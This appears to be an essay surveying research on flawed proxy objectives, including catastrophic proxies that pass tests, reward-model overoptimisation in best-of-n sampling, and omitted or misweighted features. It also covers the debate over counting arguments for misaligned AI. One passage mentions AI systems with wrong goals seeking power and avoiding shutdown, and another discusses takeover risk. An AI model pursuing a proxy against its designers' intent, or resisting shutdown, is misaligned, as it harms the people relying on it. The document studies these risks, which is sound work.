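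*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some gap between the intended goal and the trained system's objective is inevitable, because a model may be unable to represent the goal exactly, it learns from limited data, and training stops short of the best possible fit. These are good reasons to expect a gap, but they don't show that it is large at the outcomes an optimiser would choose. By the 2ε bound, a gap that stayed small everywhere would do little harm.

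A single local error is enough to break the guarantee. The junction proxy is exactly right on three of the four outcomes, and Cross and colleagues build disastrous proxies for continuous worlds by adding one thin spike at the worst outcome. They also note that the number of settings at a junction grows exponentially with the number of switches. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and a bound on the largest error must hold for every one.

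Finally, an ε that looks small may still allow a terrible outcome. Suppose futures are scored from 0, for the worst anyone can imagine, to 1, for the best, and the worst is so terrible that human extinction scores 0.99. An ε of 0.01 would then permit extinction.

A proxy's errors may also grow with the value of the outcomes. Suppose present outcomes range in value from 0 to 1 and the proxy is never wrong by more than 1% of an outcome's value. Its error on present outcomes is then at most 0.01. If a powerful optimiser can reach outcomes worth 1,000, the same percentage allows an error of 10 and a loss of nearly 20. That loss is about 2% of the best available value, but almost twenty times the difference between the best and worst present outcomes.

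## Does a low measured error rule out a disastrous objective?

A low measured error rules out a disastrous objective only if the test gives enough weight to every outcome an optimiser might choose. The 2ε bound requires the largest error over all outcomes, which nobody can check. People can instead measure how often, or by how much, a proxy differs from the target on a sample.

Cross and colleagues study an idealised version of such a test. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function passes, then let it optimise the world with no further correction. The test never makes a mistake, so any function that passes disagrees with the target no more often than the limit allows.

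A proxy counts as catastrophic only if it ruins the target under every optimiser and from every base distribution that gives all outcomes some probability. An optimiser must never lower the expected proxy value, must change nothing at zero power and, as its power grows without limit, must put all its probability on outcomes whose proxy value is as close as you like to the highest. A proxy is η-catastrophic, a milder grade, if the expected target value always ends up at η or below. At the junction, a proxy that always leads to train 1 turning alone, an outcome worth 0.4, is 0.4-catastrophic.

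The definition leaves out some dangerous proxies because it counts a proxy as catastrophic only if every optimiser of it leads to disaster. If a proxy scored both the crash and the straight run at 0.9, one optimiser might select the straight run and another the crash. That proxy isn't catastrophic under the definition, so a test that excludes every catastrophic proxy could still admit it.

### One wrong outcome

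The simplest version of the model has a finite set of outcomes, X, and values between 0 and 1. A proxy passes if it differs from the target on at most a share β of the outcomes, with all outcomes counting equally. If the target values differ and are all below 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of outcomes.

The proof has two cases. If β is below 1/|X|, even one disagreement exceeds the allowed error, so only the target itself passes, and it can't be catastrophic for itself. If β is 1/|X| or more, we can copy the target and change the value of the worst outcome to 1. The new function disagrees with the target once and gives its highest score to the worst outcome.

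The junction has four outcomes, so the threshold is 1/4. The proxy that crashes the trains is the one constructed in the proof. A stricter test could exclude it only by allowing no error at all.

The threshold changes if people regard some outcomes as perfect. No proxy value can exceed 1, so raising the worst outcome to 1 merely ties it with any perfect outcome the proxy rates correctly. A catastrophic proxy must therefore also underrate every perfect outcome. For a target with at least three different values, Cross and colleagues prove that the threshold is

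(|X_{f=1}| + 1) / |X|,

where |X_{f=1}| is the number of perfect outcomes. If the straight run at the junction were worth 1 instead of 0.9, the threshold would rise from one outcome in four to two in four. In a world of 1,000 outcomes, 99 of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about at least 10% of outcomes.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. When the straight run is worth 1 and one error is allowed, a proxy can still value the crash at 1 too, and some optimisers will then crash the trains. Another proxy can value the straight run at 0, so that train 2 always turns and the operators lose 0.3. The threshold also jumps when the best outcome's value rises from 0.999 to 1. The outcomes have barely changed, and the jump comes from the ceiling on the scale. The theorem does show that a target with many equally excellent outcomes is harder to ruin completely, because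 the proxy has to be wrong about all of them.

### A spike that the test misses

In the continuous version of the model, an outcome is a point with n coordinates, each between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The target and the proxy are continuous functions that each reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. The test is more forgiving in this version because it tolerates small errors. It draws outcomes from a probability density, and a proxy passes if the probability of an error larger than α is less than β.

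Cross and colleagues prove by construction that a catastrophic proxy passes for every target and every α and β between 0 and 1, however small.

1. Trim the target slightly, so that no value is above 1 − λ or below λ. Choosing λ as half of α (or as 1/4, if that is smaller) keeps this change within the tolerance.
2. Find an outcome b that the target rates 0, and add a narrow cone there that rises to 1.
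3. Pick any other outcome and add a narrow cone that falls to 0, so that the proxy again covers the whole range from 0 to 1.
4. Make both cones so narrow that the test has less than a β chance of drawing an outcome inside either.

The trimming makes b, the worst outcome, the only one with a proxy value of 1, so every optimiser eventually concentrates its probability around b. For example, in a one-dimensional world where the test samples uniformly, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the trimmed function never exceeds 0.95. Two cones that each cover slightly less than 0.005 of the line are narrow enough to pass the test.

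Spreading the test evenly gives no protection, because any density assigns almost no probability to a small enough region. If there is a single worst outcome and the test always checks it, the proxy must rate it correctly. But the proxy can still peak right next to that outcome, and Cross and colleagues note that η-catastrophic proxies remain for every η above 0.

The construction needs functions that can be arbitrarily steep. Suppose instead that neither function can change by more than 5 per unit of distance, so that climbing from 0 to 1 takes a distance of at least 0.2. The error between them can then change by at most 10 per unit of distance, so if it is 1 at b, it stays above 0.1 for a distance of at least 0.09 in each direction. In one dimension, with b away from the edges, an evenly spread test finds an error above 0.1 at least 18% of the time, so a test with β = 0.01 would reject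 the proxy.

Smoothness can rule out thin spikes in the error when the world has few dimensions, but this protection mostly disappears in 20 dimensions. The region where the error has to be large then fits inside a box 0.18 wide in every direction, which fills about one part in 10^15 of the space. With many dimensions, a spike can therefore be smooth and still take up too small a share of the space for any practical test to find.

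### When a low average error is enough

Average error is still informative, because in a finite world a low enough average error guarantees a good outcome. A short calculation shows how low it must be.

As in the proof of the 2ε bound, the loss is at most the sum of the errors at the best outcome and the chosen one. Let q be the smallest probability that the test gives to any outcome, and d the average error under the test. Those two errors alone contribute at least q times their sum to d, so

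loss ≤ d/q.

If a test gives every outcome some probability, a small enough average error therefore keeps the loss below any chosen level. But no fixed average error is small enough for every test, because q can be smaller still, and then the worst proxy passes.

At the junction, a crash loses 0.9. If the test counts the four outcomes equally, an average error below 0.225 rules out the crash. If the test samples outcomes as often as the unoptimised controller produces them, with one crash in a thousand, the average error must be below 0.0009. The proxy that crashes the trains has average errors of 0.25 and 0.001 on these two tests, both slightly above the limits. With twenty switches and a test that counts all outcomes equally, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires an average error of about one in ten million.

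In the continuous model q is zero, because a density gives no probability to any single point, so the calculation provides no guarantee. This is why the continuous theorem lacks the threshold that the finite theorems have.

A designer can relax the condition by giving up on unlimited optimisation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a language model that generates candidate answers and an imperfect reward model that scores them. They measure the reward model's error as the average squared error over answers from the language model, written ε². Their guarantees also depend on *coverage*, which compares the language model with some better policy that one would like to match. Coverage is the average, under the better policy, of the probability that policy gives an answer divided by the probability the language model gives it. The number is low when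 the language model already produces good answers fairly often. (A low number means good coverage.)

Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of picking the answer, and any coverage number C of at least 16 that some policy attains, there is a true reward and a reward model with typical error ε for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least ¼√(C·ε²). They also give a method whose shortfall is never more than a constant times √(C·ε²). If ε is 0.01 and the coverage number is 16, the first result means that the shortfall is at least 0.01 on some problem. With a coverage number of 10,000, that minimum rises to 0.25, although the measured error is the same.

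Coverage at the junction is excellent. The better policy sends both trains straight every time, and the unoptimised controller does so a third of the time, so C is 3. The average squared error, ε², is 0.001, so √(C·ε²) is about 0.055, leaving out the constant. A suitably restrained method should therefore do well with this proxy, but unlimited optimisation still crashes the trains. These results are consistent because the theorem of Cross and colleagues concerns what happens in the limit, and the method of Huang and colleagues stops short of it.

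Best-of-n sampling shows the transition. Huang and colleagues' bound for this method has two terms. One shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as √(n·ε²), because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. In the junction example, the growing term is about 0.13 at n = 16 and reaches 1, the full range of values, at n = 1,000. Best-of-1,000 sampling crashes the trains 63% of the time.

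These guarantees assume that rewards have a fixed maximum. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) examines what happens without one, measuring the reward model by its error on pairs of answers. Suppose the reward model gives every answer in some small region the same top score. A selection method cannot tell these answers apart, and it will pick some of them less often than others. If the true reward puts all its value on the answers picked least, the regret can grow without limit while the pairwise error shrinks towards zero. The regret comes from missing very valuable answers that the reward model never singled out, rather than from choosing a disastrous one.

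### How many of the passing objectives are bad?

The theorems show only that a disastrous proxy can pass a strict test. Cross and colleagues say their spiked function isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass such a test to be well aligned.

Suppose values at the junction can only run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Then 41 functions agree with the target on at least three of the four outcomes. These are the target itself and, for each outcome, ten versions that change only that outcome's value. One of the 41 ranks the crash first, and another ties it with the straight run. The other 39 never lead to a crash, though several make a train turn unnecessarily.

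The count is much worse in a larger world. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes, the best of them worth 0.9, and a proxy gives wrong values to 100 of them chosen at random. If the wrong values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.9 is more than 99.99%, so an optimiser will almost certainly choose an outcome that the proxy overrates. Because the errors are placed at random, that outcome is on average no better than one picked blindly, and it is the worst of all only about one time in a thousand. Whether this is a disaster depends on what an average outcome is worth. If nearly all possible arrangements of the world are worthless, as Yudkowsky supposes, optimising almost any proxy of this kind loses almost all the available value.

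This is a version of the counting argument for expecting misaligned AI. In the usual version, only a tiny share of possible goals are good, and nearly all the others give a capable system reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. The philosopher William MacAskill attributes this reasoning to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and rejects it. He objects that we can infer little about which goals are likely from the share that are bad, just as someone aiming a gun may well hit the target even though most directions would miss it.

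The objection is correct about my 1,000-outcome example. I got its result by scattering errors at random, and no training method does that.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that the size of the target still determines how good the aim must be. If someone fires a musket at a target beyond the Moon, we can predict a miss without knowing the shooter's intentions. On this view, there are two ways to give a system human values. The first is to write them down exactly, which philosophers have failed to do for millennia. The second is to make the system want to work out what people value, which requires a training signal known to produce that motive. Human behaviour can't be that signal, because it comes from inconsistent drives that the system would need to untangle and not just copy.

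This reply rightly focuses on how the spread of training's errors compares with the size of the safe set. But it supports the musket comparison mostly with the fact that nobody has a method known to work. That is a good reason to doubt any guarantee of success, but a weaker reason to be confident of failure, because a method could work before anyone can prove that it does.

Yudkowsky now relies less on near misses. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger quotes him as saying that current technology is too crude to produce the kind of near miss his older essay described. He expects a system whose goals look roughly right on the training data but reach their maximum somewhere very different from where its designers hoped, rather than one that has most human values but lacks music.

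That is a very wide miss by the largest error but a close one by average error on the training data, and the spiked proxy of Cross and colleagues has the same form. So Yudkowsky's newer position drops the scenario in which training gets most of the components right, but it still concerns objectives that would pass an ordinary test.

MacAskill answered Bensinger that none of this shows an AI takeover to be overwhelmingly likely. He puts the risk between 1% and 10%, depending on how one defines it, and asks how anyone can be sure that all present work on alignment will prove insufficient, including work done with the help of AI systems near human level. They disagree about how accurate training is or could become, which can't be determined by counting goals or proving an existence theorem.

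### Does simplicity favour the target?

A better estimate would weight each function by how readily training finds it. Cross and colleagues point to evidence that machine learning generally favours simple functions, and suggest a *simplicity prior* as a natural model. This prior halves a function's probability for every additional bit in the shortest program that computes it. A spike then seems unlikely, because computing the target with an exception added normally takes a longer program than computing the target alone.

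However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The formal version uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many of these. One machine might have a built-in one-bit instruction that computes the proxy which crashes the trains, giving that proxy a large share of the probability. On another machine, the same function might need an extra 100 bits, which divides its probability by about 10^30. As Cross and colleagues observe, the choice of machine can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes. To get a result, one would need to know which machine resembles the training process.

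By a standard theorem, changing the universal machine changes the length of the shortest program for any function by at most a constant. This constant hardly matters when the programs are long enough, but a constant of 100 bits can reverse a comparison between two particular functions.

Even with a sensible machine, a preference for simplicity doesn't always favour the target. Specifying an arbitrary outcome as an exception among a million takes about 20 bits, but the rule "give the worst outcome the top score" is short however many outcomes there are. If human values take a long program to describe, and a much shorter program agrees with them on nearly all the test cases, a preference for simplicity also favours the shorter one. This preference makes elaborate spikes less likely but crude proxies more likely. How dangerous a crude proxy is depends on which outcomes it gets wrong.

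### Can a network learn which objectives are close?

The theorems use simple, explicit measures of distance, but perhaps a network could learn a better one. Wentworth and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued about this in 2019 in the discussion of Grace's earlier essay on whether value is fragile.

Wentworth argued that the fragility argument doesn't claim that any distance from the true values loses everything. But nobody knows which measure of distance matters. Outcomes that seem similar to a person may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and outcomes that are close together there may differ disastrously to a person. Value is fragile under many simple mathematical measures of distance.

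Shah answered that this is a reason to learn the distance. Simple handwritten rules for vision or speech recognition would be just as fragile, and machine learning handles both tasks well. Adversarial examples are the natural counterexample, but Shah attributed them to poor data. He thought a network that saw objects in many more conditions, and could also touch, hear and act on them, should end up with roughly the human concept of a tree. He did not claim that the same data would teach it what people value.

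Wentworth was willing to grant the trees. He gave three reasons to think that values are different:

- values depend on what someone would want in situations that never arise;
- a system can predict the physical world well without ever treating anything in it as an agent with values;
- people agree about what a tree is far more than they agree about values, or even about what values are.

The second reason is somewhat weaker now. Language models learn by predicting human writing, much of which is about what people want and why. A model with no representation of human values would predict that writing badly. The first reason still looks strong, because an optimiser would bring about situations that nobody has yet had reason to write about.

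Shah and Wentworth eventually found that they were asking different questions. Shah was predicting what networks will learn. Wentworth wanted a way to check that a network's concept matches the human one, and thought that safety work without such a check was nearly useless. He compared such work to building the world's largest bridge on the grounds that earlier bridges had stood. Another participant suggested that adversarial examples might be weak evidence here, since they may turn up only when somebody searches for them. But an optimiser searches for high scores, and that search could turn them up too.

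Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who later reviewed the debate, thought that both sides had left out part of the question. He treats value fragility as a measure of sensitivity, which depends on what one changes and on how the world then develops. The same small change may be ruinous if made to the utility function of a perfect maximiser but harmless if made to the training of a system that is learning a representation of human values.

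Turner's distinction shows a gap between the theorems and practice. Cross and colleagues alter the finished function directly, one outcome at a time. Engineers can't do that. They alter the data, the order of the examples or the random starting point, which changes the learned function in many places at once. Some functions in the neighbourhood may be impossible to reach this way, while others that look complicated on paper may be easy to reach because the data contain the same mistake many times.

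Wentworth replied that it is still useful to separate the question about values from the details of a scenario. One can first ask under which measures of distance value is fragile, and then ask which measure applies in a given scenario. In a world run by competing companies, for example, outcomes with similar profits might count as close. In his rough model, the loss of value near the best outcome depends on the direction of the move away from it. If value is 1 − 100x² − 0.01y², a move of 0.1 along x loses all the value, while the same move along y loses a ten-thousandth of it. Mistakes about the objective therefore matter a great deal if the world allows an optimiser to vary x, but hardly matter if it can vary only y.

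Wentworth said that the model had many problems. One is that it describes only the area around the best outcome, and the spiked proxy leads the optimiser outside that area.

Experiments can at least show whether ordinary training leaves errors of the dangerous kind. Huang and colleagues used a reward model to choose among a language model's answers to school mathematics problems, which have known solutions. As they drew more candidates, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers stayed high. Training had therefore left errors in the reward model that sampling from the language model was enough to find, without anyone having to construct overrated answers. The harm was some lost accuracy, so the reward model was far from a catastrophic proxy in the sense of Cross and colleagues. But sampling only reaches answers that the language model already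 gives with some probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a stronger search would find.

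## What happens when an objective omits a value or weighs it wrongly?

Cross and colleagues' spiked proxies make the odd mistake of giving the worst outcome the top score. Leaving out something people value is a much more common mistake, since many values are hard to measure. It can also be very harmful, because an optimiser tends to push an omitted feature as low as it can go. Weighting a feature slightly wrongly is often far less harmful, but some proxies with nearly correct weights do as much damage as proxies that omit a feature.

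### What happens to an omitted feature

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes a state of the world by L numbers, one for each feature that people value. More of any feature is always better, but every feature uses a shared resource such as money or attention, and a state is possible only if its features together use no more than is available. Each feature also has a lower bound. The designer supplies a subset proxy, which rises with some of the features and doesn't depend on the rest. The optimiser then changes the world gradually until the proxy score is as high as possible.

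If this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state. If one were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy score. Using those resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts would raise the score, so the process would not have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that chooses which posts to show people. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four scores, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. They found the same result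 when any other pair was rewarded.

Suppose the system starts with scores of 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the optimiser raises each of these to about 7.1 and lowers the other two to 0. The total falls to 14.1, although a score of 5 on everything would have given 20.

The argument about lower bounds does not depend on the target. Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of the model, that it therefore also covers proxies chosen because they correlate with what people value. Suppose only x has value, and the designer rewards y because the two have usually gone together. If x and y compete for resources, the optimiser cuts x to its minimum to get more y, and the correlation disappears. Neth's example is a university department that rewards the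 number of publications. Its members stop spending time on originality and publish many variations on one paper.

However, the argument assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources, which is often false. Suppose a restaurant's owners reward the manager only for meals sold, but customers don't come back after a bad meal. The manager spends a share x of the budget on quantity and a share y on quality, and sales are proportional to x^0.8·y^0.2. Sales are highest when 20% of the budget goes to quality, so the manager spends that much even though the reward doesn't include quality. If the owners' target is √(xy), this split scores 0.4, compared with 0.5 for an equal split. An omitted feature is safe to the extent that the rewarded features depend on it.

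### How far value can fall

An optimiser can drive an omitted feature to its minimum without lowering the target value. Neth gives an example with a budget of x + y ≤ 5, a target of x + 2y and a proxy that counts only y. The optimiser puts the whole budget into y and reaches a target value of 10. This is the highest possible value, because a unit of x uses as much of the budget as a unit of y but adds only half as much to the target.

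Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Their condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every level of value u, the states that fit the budget and are worth at least u form a compact set when the lower bounds on features are ignored. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that exceeds the budget or is worth less than u.

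They prove that this condition is equivalent to a pessimistic conclusion. For any subset proxy, any feature it omits and any level of value, however low, optimising the proxy eventually takes the target down to that level or below if the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough.

The conclusion follows from the condition because of what happens at the highest-scoring state worth at least u, which exists because the set of such states is compact. From there, the optimiser can lower the omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, provided the lower bound leaves room. The new state has a higher proxy score, so it must be worth less than u. An optimiser that keeps raising the score will eventually reach only states worth less than u.

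Neth's main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and the target is x + y. The budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, and neither feature can fall below 0. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to a state with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

At that point, a small amount of resources would produce about nineteen times as much beauty as happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value that a feature adds per unit of resources its *sensitivity*. They show that, under some technical assumptions about how values and resource use add up, their condition holds if each feature's sensitivity declines towards zero as its quantity grows. Such diminishing returns are common. They also make optimising the proxy wasteful, because it keeps putting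 resources into features that are already plentiful.

If beauty could fall to −10 in Neth's example, the optimiser would lower it that far. The resources saved would add 0.07 units of happiness, but the total value would fall from 4.25 to about −5.7.

### Worse than before?

Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to show that optimisation makes things worse. The same proxy leads to the same final state, worth 4.25, wherever the world starts. This is a decline from (3, 3), worth 6, but a small improvement on (2, 2), worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases because the target and the budget are the same. The world that starts at (2, 2) is protected by beauty's lower bound of 0. With a lower bound of −0.3, optimisation would leave even that world slightly worse off, at about 3.96.

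The final state can also be much worse than the states on the way to it. Neither starting point uses the whole budget. If the optimiser spends the unused resources before it cuts beauty, it goes from (2, 2) to (4, 2), worth 6, then gives up two units of beauty for a quarter of a unit of happiness. From (3, 3) it passes through (3.58, 3), worth 6.58, which is nearly the best total available. Stopping there would avoid almost all the loss. Neth recommends stopping once things get worse, which is possible only if someone can tell that they have.

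An optimiser that had to keep beauty constant would end at these same intermediate states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Suppose the proxy is the target with all omitted features fixed at their present levels. If the optimiser never changes those features, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the target. They acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large set of features that nobody has listed.

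Neth also considers Compactness too strong, because no target with a lowest possible value can satisfy it. Suppose an S-shaped function squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than others. Optimising the proxy still moves the world from (3, 3) to a worse state. But every state is now worth at least 0, so for u = 0 the set includes every state within the budget, however low its beauty. That set isn't compact, so the theorem no longer applies. It is reasonable to believe there is a limit to how bad things can get, and whether an omission does harm shouldn't depend on that limit.

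He proposes two conditions to replace it:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that is best for the target, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start.

Full optimisation of the proxy minimises all the omitted features, so Minimal Balance implies that the result is not the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that the result is worse than the starting point. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points because the best state contains beauty. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty can match the starting value of 6, but it fails from (2, 2).

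Neth defends Minimal Balance by imagining the features as parties bargaining over fixed resources. A good settlement would give something to at least one party that the proxy fails to represent. To defend Actual Balance, he must also assume that the present world is already somewhat well-rounded. He finds this plausible because there is usually some reason for the way things are.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it identifies the right practical question. Would a world with none of the omitted feature be worse than the present one, even if everything the proxy rewards were as good as possible? The answer can change as resources grow. With a budget of 200 instead of 20, the proxy for happiness leads to about (7.64, 0). This is better than (3, 3), so Actual Balance fails. But the best state is now worth 13.3, so the regret has risen from 2.4 to about 5.7. A more capable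 optimiser can leave people better off than today but further short of the best outcome available to them.

For a feature such as conscious experience, the balance may hold at any budget, if Yudkowsky is right about its importance.

Neth calls the regret *ideal proxy loss* and the fall from the starting value *actual proxy loss*. In his example, ideal proxy loss is 2.4 from either start, while actual proxy loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Ideal proxy loss is also the most value worth giving up to find and optimise the target itself. The balance conditions depend only on how states are ranked, so they determine whether these losses are positive but not how large they are. On the S-shaped scale from 0 to 1, for example, the fall from (3, 3) is only about 0.01.

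### The right features with the wrong trade-offs

Adding the missing features to the proxy doesn't solve the problem by itself. Cross and colleagues study tradeoff proxies, which rise with every feature the target rises with. An optimiser of such a proxy makes every available improvement to one feature that doesn't lower another, so it ends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no such improvement remains.

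But it may end anywhere on that frontier. For any bounded set of feasible states, Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier has a target value of η or less. So all tradeoff proxies are in the safe set, even under unlimited optimisation, only if every point on the frontier has a target value above η.

A simple case shows how to build such a proxy. Let the feasible states have x + y ≤ 1, and suppose someone wants the optimiser to choose x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. The following proxy will do it:

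min(x − 0.8, y − 0.2) + 0.01(x + y).

The score rises with both features, but moving along the frontier in either direction lowers it by making one of the two brackets negative. Replacing 0.8 and 0.2 with 1 and 0 makes the optimiser choose the state with no y. The general proof handles frontiers of any shape by constructing a surface of equal proxy value that touches the feasible set only at the chosen point.

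One paper gives the example of a restaurant manager who chooses between serving many cheap meals and fewer good ones. The proxy counts both meals and customer satisfaction, and the manager has accurate figures for each. Even so, under some ways of weighting the two, optimising the proxy leads the restaurant to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Reaching the worst state is harder. A tradeoff proxy can do this for some target only if the feasible set contains a state that, compared with any other, is strictly better on at least one feature and strictly worse on at least one other. The tilted diamond that Cross and colleagues draw has two such states, because its left corner is also its highest point and its right corner is also its lowest. They consider such shapes unnatural. If a restaurant can always serve fewer meals at the same quality, every point on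 its frontier is better than some wasteful alternative, so a tradeoff proxy can't produce the worst result. This guarantee is weak, since a restaurant full of miserable customers may be only slightly better than an empty one.

The shape of the frontier also affects milder losses. Cross and colleagues mention a target of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b. If the frontier is the straight line a + b = 1, the optimiser puts everything into b and loses half the available value. If it is the quarter circle a² + b² = 1, the optimiser chooses more b than a but loses only 20%. On the circle, gaining the last units of b requires giving up a lot of a, so the optimiser keeps some of a even when the proxy overrates b.

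The neighbourhood in this theorem contains every continuous function that rises with the right features, including proxies that give one unit of meals the same value as a million units of satisfaction. Few people would call such an objective nearly correct. To judge nearly correct weights, one has to fix the weights and calculate the loss.

### The same mistake under different targets

Suppose an optimiser divides one unit of resources between two features, so that x + y = 1. Three proxies each contain a different mistake. The proxy x omits y. The proxy 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y includes both features and gives each diminishing returns, but it gives x 50% more weight than y. The proxy 0.51x + 0.49y has nearly equal weights but no diminishing returns.

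All four targets below treat the two features equally, so an equal split is always among the best. The table gives the share of the best value that each proxy loses under full optimisation.

| Target | Proxy x | Proxy 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y | Proxy 0.51x + 0.49y |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, y) | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| √(xy) | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| √x + √y | 29% | 0.5% | 29% |
| x + y | 0% | 0% | 0% |

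With the target √(xy), an equal split is worth 0.5. Omitting y leads to x = 1 and y = 0, which is worth nothing. The logarithmic proxy leads to x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, which is worth 0.49. The linear proxy leads to the same choice as omitting y, because a unit of x adds 0.51 to the score and a unit of y adds 0.49, however much x the optimiser already has.

Correcting the linear weights to exactly 0.5 each wouldn't help, because every split would then have the same score and the optimiser could pick any of them, including the worst. The linear proxy has the wrong shape. The logarithmic proxy has much less accurate weights, but it makes the last bit of y so valuable that the optimiser never gives it up.

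The rows differ in how far one feature can substitute for the other. Under √(xy), the features are complements: more of one makes the other more valuable, and without any y, no amount of x has value. Under √x + √y, each feature has diminishing returns but contributes independently, so losing y doesn't reduce the value of x. Under x + y, the features are interchangeable, so replacing y with an equal amount of x loses no value.

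The loss can also depend on the number of features. Suppose n features share one unit of resources, and optimising a proxy that omits one feature splits the resources equally among the rest. If the target is the sum of the features' square roots, the loss is 29% with two features, about 5% with ten and 0.5% with a hundred. If the target is their product, the loss is always 100%. In Yudkowsky's boredom example, the number of human values therefore affects the loss only if the values add rather than multiply.

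These percentages also depend on the scale of the target. Squaring √x + √y doesn't change which split is better, but it increases the omission loss from 29% to 50%. Comparing the percentages therefore makes sense only if the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another, and if zero marks a natural point, such as no value.

### Why small errors in the weights are often cheap

The loss from the logarithmic proxy is only 2% because a smooth function is nearly flat around its peak. If the chosen x is a distance d from the best one, 0.5, the share of the target √(xy) lost is approximately 2d². An error of 0.1 therefore reduces the target by 2%, and an error of 0.01 reduces it by only 0.02%. Economists call such a loss *second-order* because it shrinks with the square of the error.

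The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen relied on this fact in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (1985). A firm that sets its price slightly wrong loses only a second-order amount of profit, so it has little reason to correct the mistake. But they argued that such mistakes can have first-order effects on the whole economy. Proxies can have a similar problem. If x and y are two people's shares, optimising the logarithmic proxy lowers the target by only 2%, but one person loses a fifth of their share.

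An error in the weights has to pass through the optimiser before it becomes a distance d. Let e be the slope of the proxy at the target's best point, where it should be zero, and let c be the proxy's curvature, meaning how quickly that slope changes. The optimiser moves away from the best point until the slope is zero, which takes a distance of about e/c. If the target's own curvature is h, then

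loss ≈ ½·h·(e/c)².

For the logarithmic proxy, e is 0.4 and c is 4, so the optimiser moves 0.1. The target's curvature is 2, which gives a loss of 0.01, or 2% of 0.5. The linear proxy has a slope of only 0.02 but no curvature, so the optimiser keeps moving until it runs out of y.

So curvature in the target increases the value lost from a given displacement, but curvature in the proxy keeps the displacement small. A designer who is unsure of the weights can gain more from including diminishing returns than from estimating the weights a little more accurately. This supports Grace's suspicion that putting a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy need not be a disaster, provided the learned objective also has roughly the right curvature.

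The approximation requires a smooth target whose best point is in the interior, with some of every feature. The target min(x, y) has a sharp peak, where its slope changes suddenly. Moving x from 0.5 to 0.6 then loses 20% of the value, and an error a tenth as large loses a tenth as much instead of a hundredth. When the best point is at an edge, small errors may lose nothing unless they change which edge scores highest under the proxy. For example, if the target is x + 2y on the same budget, optimising any linear proxy with more weight on y gives the best outcome, and optimising any with more weight on x loses half the value.

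A small reward for the wrong thing can dominate an agent's behaviour if the agent can collect it repeatedly, even when the rest of the objective is correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an agent with a terminal goal, valuable in itself, and an instrumental goal, useful only as a means to it. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything again. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 for being at the instrumental goal. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays at the instrumental goal permanently.

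Suppose M is 100 and each visit to the terminal goal takes 1,000 steps in all. Pursuing that goal earns an average of 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The mistaken reward of 5 is only a twentieth of M, but the agent earns fifty times as much over time by collecting it at every step. To keep the agent moving towards the terminal goal, the designer would have to reduce the mistaken reward to less than 0.1, a thousandth of M.

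## How does the result change as optimisation pressure rises?

Unlimited optimisation of a flawed proxy can lose everything, but real optimisers usually stop short of that. How well they do before stopping depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example of a language model with three possible outputs. The target value of an output is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy is a reward that puts 60% of its weight on acceptability and 40% on a spurious feature, which is strongest in the third output.

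| Output | Base probability | Target value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

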